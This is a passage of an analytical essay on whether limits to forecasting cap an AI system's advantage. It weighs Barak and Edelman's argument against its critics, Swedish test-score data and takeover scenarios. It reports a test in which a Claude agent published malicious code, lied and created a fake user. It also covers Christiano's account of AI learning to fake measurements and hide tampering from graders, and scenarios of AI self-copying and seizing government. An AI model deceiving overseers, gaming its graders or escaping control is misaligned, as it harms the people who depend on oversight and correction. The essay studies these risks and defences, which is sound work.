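2. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a choice of shares to hold for a week. It is long-term if nobody can tell whether the strategy works until someone has carried it out, as with a plan to raise a company's value over a decade.
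3. The further ahead anyone looks, the larger the error, until the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, extra intelligence adds little.
4. AI should therefore have a large advantage in engineering and a small one in leadership, where decisions play out over years and depend on many people.
5. People with short-term AI would get most of the benefits of AI, so an AI with long-term plans would not dominate them.

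Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The advisers have to explain how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as market share. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after working through a huge tree of replies. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such "three-dimensional chess" would help in the real world, where surprises soon make such long calculations useless.

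Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train AI mainly on short tasks. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, 35% of attempts will get through 10 steps, but only about one in 38,000 will get through 100. A system that learns from rewards at the end of a 100-step task would almost never receive one. They think systems trained on short tasks would, by default, have no long-term goals.

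The third step fits the evidence on weather and economic growth, where forecasts soon become no better than the historical average. But a small advantage in short-range decisions can still decide who wins a long contest. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay that many chaotic systems eventually lose all trace of how they started, whereas wealth and technology keep accumulating. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows 1% faster each month because it makes slightly better decisions. After ten years it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival, even if neither can forecast more than a month ahead.

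Barak replied that long-range outcomes combine a trend, which a simple rule can predict well, with noise that nobody can predict. He may be right about who would forecast better, but he doesn't address whose decisions would produce the better trend.

### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support the fourth step with scores from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched these scores to the men's later occupations. The average score is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

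| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
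| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors and lawyers scored higher on intelligence tests than politicians and chief executives, but earned less. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer-range decisions. They argue that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

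Part of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Barak and Edelman count a decision as long-range if it involves many people as well as a long time, yet chief executives of larger companies scored higher, and those at the largest scored almost as high as lawyers and judges. Medical and law schools also select people by academic results, unlike voters and company boards, so the scores may partly reflect how people enter each profession.

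Leaders could also have moderate intelligence scores because intelligence is only one of many things they need. Suppose that ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charisma and stamina, contribute equally to success, and that companies choose people from the top 1% on the total. On average, these people would be 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 0.84 (2.67/√10) above it on each trait. That is almost exactly the average intelligence score of chief executives at large companies. Yet in this model, extra intelligence helps equally at every level. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and average in everything else, would have a higher total than 99.9% of people.

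The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and nobody knows whether intelligence keeps helping at such extremes. But the example shows that the Swedish scores are as consistent with steady returns to intelligence as with fading ones. Barak and Edelman add that companies would surely hire cleverer chief executives if it helped, given how much they pay them. That argument covers only human candidates, who rarely combine exceptional intelligence with everything else the job requires.

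### Diminishing returns and the size of the advantage

Heninger and Johnson, in their reply for AI Impacts, agree that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, but they argue that a cleverer planner can still keep improving. Even where nobody can forecast in detail, it is hard to find good rules of thumb and to know when to use them, so more intelligence still helps, though each gain helps less than the one before. They conclude that an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that diminishing returns don't reduce it to nearly zero. People also do many things badly for reasons unrelated to chaos.

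On manipulation, Barak and Edelman say that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. One reader replied that a person is still much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Doubling the person's intelligence might add almost nothing to that large advantage.

### The essay's premises and the AI of 2026

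When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for reaching a goal, had worked well mainly in games. Developers now use it to train agents that work on their own for hours. In February 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since surpassed, could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. *AI 157: Burn the Boats* quotes METR's warning that this figure is extremely noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's test tasks.

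This weakens the premise that training on long tasks is impractical, but it hardly tests the claim about strategy. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 140 times METR's estimate. Software tasks also suit AI training unusually well because a computer can quickly check whether the code works. They are short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, even if they take days. AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has tested whether it would make better decisions than a human chief executive over ten years.

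Barak and Edelman also hoped that AI with only short-term goals would not try to take power. A test this year by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that such an AI can still come into conflict with people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an account of the test by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human ratings. A Claude agent published malicious code to complete a challenge. When the maintainer of the affected software got in the way, the agent lied about what it had done and created a false user to vouch for the code. The institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, reported no harm.

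Anyone could check whether the agent had completed the challenge, so its goal was short-term. The agent needed very little foresight, because it could respond to each obstacle as it appeared. The incident shows that deception does not require a long-term plan, though one case under test conditions does not establish that such agents would seek lasting power.

### Three kinds of takeover plan

Takeover scenarios differ greatly in how much an AI has to predict, and in what happens when it is wrong:

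| Plan | What the AI has to predict | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One remark starts a long chain of events | How every person and event in the chain will affect the next | The plan fails |
| A new technology works almost first time | How a complicated system will behave before anyone has built it | The AI has to experiment, and people may notice |
| Many fast copies gather money, allies and access to computers | What each action will do before the next observation | The AI loses time or resources, and people may notice |

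The story of the AI whose remark slightly changes its operator's tone of voice belongs in the first row. For a chain of 30 events to have an even chance of success, the AI would have to predict each one with almost 98% reliability, without seeing how the earlier ones turned out. Many of the events would depend on strangers it had no data about. More computing power would not supply that data, so the limits on foresight nearly rule out this kind of plan.

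An AI could make the plan easier by staying in contact with the people involved and sending new messages when something went wrong. The revised plan would need only short forecasts, but it would give people more chances to notice it.

### A technology that has to work first time

Yudkowsky has described one way a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. The AI gets unwitting people to make a simple microscopic device, which then builds more advanced ones. These spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this scenario a lower bound because he expected a real superintelligence to find something better.

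In 2023, titotal, the computational physicist who wrote about passwords and band gaps, asked whether an AI could carry out each part of such a plan within the first few tries and with almost no experiments:

| What the AI has to do | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Deceive the people who help it | Easy, with a small risk that someone becomes suspicious |
| Make the first device work | Unlikely |
| Get the first device to build a better one | Impossible without mistakes, but mistakes would do little harm |
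| Turn the result into a weapon that works on everyone | Probably impossible |
| Coordinate it around the whole planet | Probably impossible |

titotal put the chance that at least one part would defeat the AI above 99%. The reasoning behind the guesses is that each prediction would rest on another uncertain one, in systems far harder to calculate than the materials for which physicists' best methods still miss by several per cent.

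The 99% figure is less certain than it looks. If the first and third parts would succeed and the other three were independent, those three could each have no more than about a 22% chance of success for the figure to hold. Chances that low are possible, but titotal calls the numbers guesses and claims no expertise in biology or weapons. AlphaFold also showed that a learned shortcut can sometimes solve a problem that seemed to require impossibly large calculations.

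Several readers objected that ruling out one plan is weak evidence that an AI would fail, because it could choose among many. It could, for example, rely on existing technology and avoid most of the difficult calculations. One reader compared this to expecting to lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess even though he doesn't play perfectly. titotal replied that some tasks really are impossible, so anyone who believes in a workable plan should argue for it instead of assuming that a superintelligence would find one. titotal also granted that the analysis does not rule out world domination by other means.

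People can't list every plan available to a cleverer opponent, so the failure of one example plan is weak evidence that all plans would fail. The example is also weak evidence that a fast and secret plan exists, because its hardest parts assume the AI has the abilities in dispute.

### Success without omniscience

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who have nevertheless built cities and travelled to the Moon. Conspirators have also overthrown governments without being able to forecast wars or economies years ahead.

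To avoid this objection, a sceptic has to claim that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That claim is hard to defend, because the sceptic would have to explain why human science can still be expected to progress and rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system. A double pendulum, for instance, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

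Given this objection, chaos alone is not enough to show that an AI takeover is impossible. How large an AI's advantage would be is a separate question, and the human record is mixed evidence on it, since many conspiracies fail.

In a comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks it will eventually be possible to build an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people who cooperate, think 100 times faster than humans and control trillions of robots. They would do about 120,000 times as much thinking as today's humanity, and none of them would need to predict the weather a month ahead. Byrnes concludes that AI could far exceed human ability without being omniscient, and that Heninger and Johnson should have treated these as separate questions.

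Byrnes's example needs far more computing power than is feasible. Even if one brain needs only 10¹² operations per second, the lowest of the usual estimates, running this workforce for a year would take about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. That is hundreds of times what the world's electricity supply could power with today's chips. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 330 million such workers at human speed on the lowest estimate, but only 3,300 if each needs 10¹⁷ operations per second. A realistic version of his argument therefore depends heavily on how efficient AI becomes. Adding workers also doesn't speed up all work, since a thousand more scientists can't make a month-long experiment finish in a day.

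Still, a smaller workforce could have a decisive advantage in fields where people now need years of skilled labour, such as finding weaknesses in software. Tight limits on long-range forecasting would hardly affect that advantage. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay made this point against their conclusion, arguing that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short-term plans where it did have an advantage.

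### A warning that assumes no special foresight

Field reports that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, so nobody has a record of accurate forecasts to support or correct them.

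The warning rests on how developers train AI. They reward a system for answers that score well, which is not the same as teaching it to help people, and systems are learning to get high scores by misleading whoever grades them. Christiano had explained how this could lead to long-term goals in a reply to Barak and Edelman:

1. A company rewards an AI for writing software that seems to run well. The AI learns that it can also earn rewards by faking the measurements.
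2. A month later, the company discovers the faking and trains the AI not to do it.
3. The AI may learn not to fake measurements, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of faking that people discover within a month.
4. If the company keeps penalising whatever it discovers later, it may end up selecting systems that care about hiding their behaviour for longer and longer.

This challenges Barak and Edelman's view that short-term training gives AI short-term goals. The AI needs only a fair idea of what its graders will catch, not exceptional forecasting ability. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that an AI could hide its tampering so well, because some of the damage would surface and companies would act to protect their profits. Christiano's process depends on companies choosing a quick fix over finding the cause, and they might not.

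*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the takeover scenario that Christiano described to Patel. A group of AI agents takes control of the company that built it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the systems that run the internet and overthrow the US government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports another lecture, in which Christiano said that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another.

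Human politicians and criminals already use most of these methods, and can adjust them as they go. The scenario's weaker points are whether the agents could get enough electricity, stay coordinated and keep defenders from switching off the computers they depend on. On the lowest estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, billions of copies could run in a handful of very large data centres, but on the highest they would need far more electricity than the world generates.

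### If the ceiling on foresight is low

A low ceiling on prediction would make secret plans that have to work the first time much less likely, because an AI would have to test its ideas. titotal expects this to slow a takeover, cause mistakes that even a perfect reasoner couldn't avoid, and give people more chances to discover it. An AI that could calculate everything might finish in weeks, but one that needed a laboratory might have to rent a building, hire staff and invent a cover story, and any employee could become suspicious. If each experiment had a 3% chance of alerting someone, the risk of discovery would be 14% over five experiments and 78% over fifty. titotal therefore suggests watching for experiments run by AI.

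Trial and error is easiest to notice when it looks different from normal work. Physical experiments with dangerous materials would often stand out, but software experiments inside an AI company might not, because the company's computers already run thousands of them. Christiano's scenario begins inside such a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his concern that companies' risk assessment methods may not be good enough to detect when things start to go wrong. People might also misread the signs. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that the public might not know whether to blame an AI, a government that was abusing AI or a technology company.

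Warning signs protect people only if defenders learn from them. Suppose an AI's first attempt to take power has a 5% chance of success. If defenders changed nothing, twenty independent attempts by similar systems would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If defenders halved the chance of success after every failure, the total chance would stay below 10% however many attempts followed. Tight limits on foresight make early failures more likely, so they are most valuable to defenders who investigate those failures and fix the cause.

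The same limits on prediction apply to defenders. Even with AI forecasters of their own, they can't reliably predict which plan an AI will try, so they need protections that work against many plans. Barak and Edelman recommend using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it meets its security requirements. Such software would block a class of attacks without anyone having to foresee each one, and would also protect against human criminals.

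Christiano objected that people would come to rely on AI to restrain other AI. If the defending systems had learned to game their graders too, they might join the attackers. The reliability of the defending systems may then matter more than the attackers' ability to predict events six months ahead.

Speed also matters. If officials take a week to agree on a response, an AI that thinks 100 times faster has almost two years of thinking time, and it can keep acting on new information while they talk. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by deciding in advance who may shut a system down and on what evidence.
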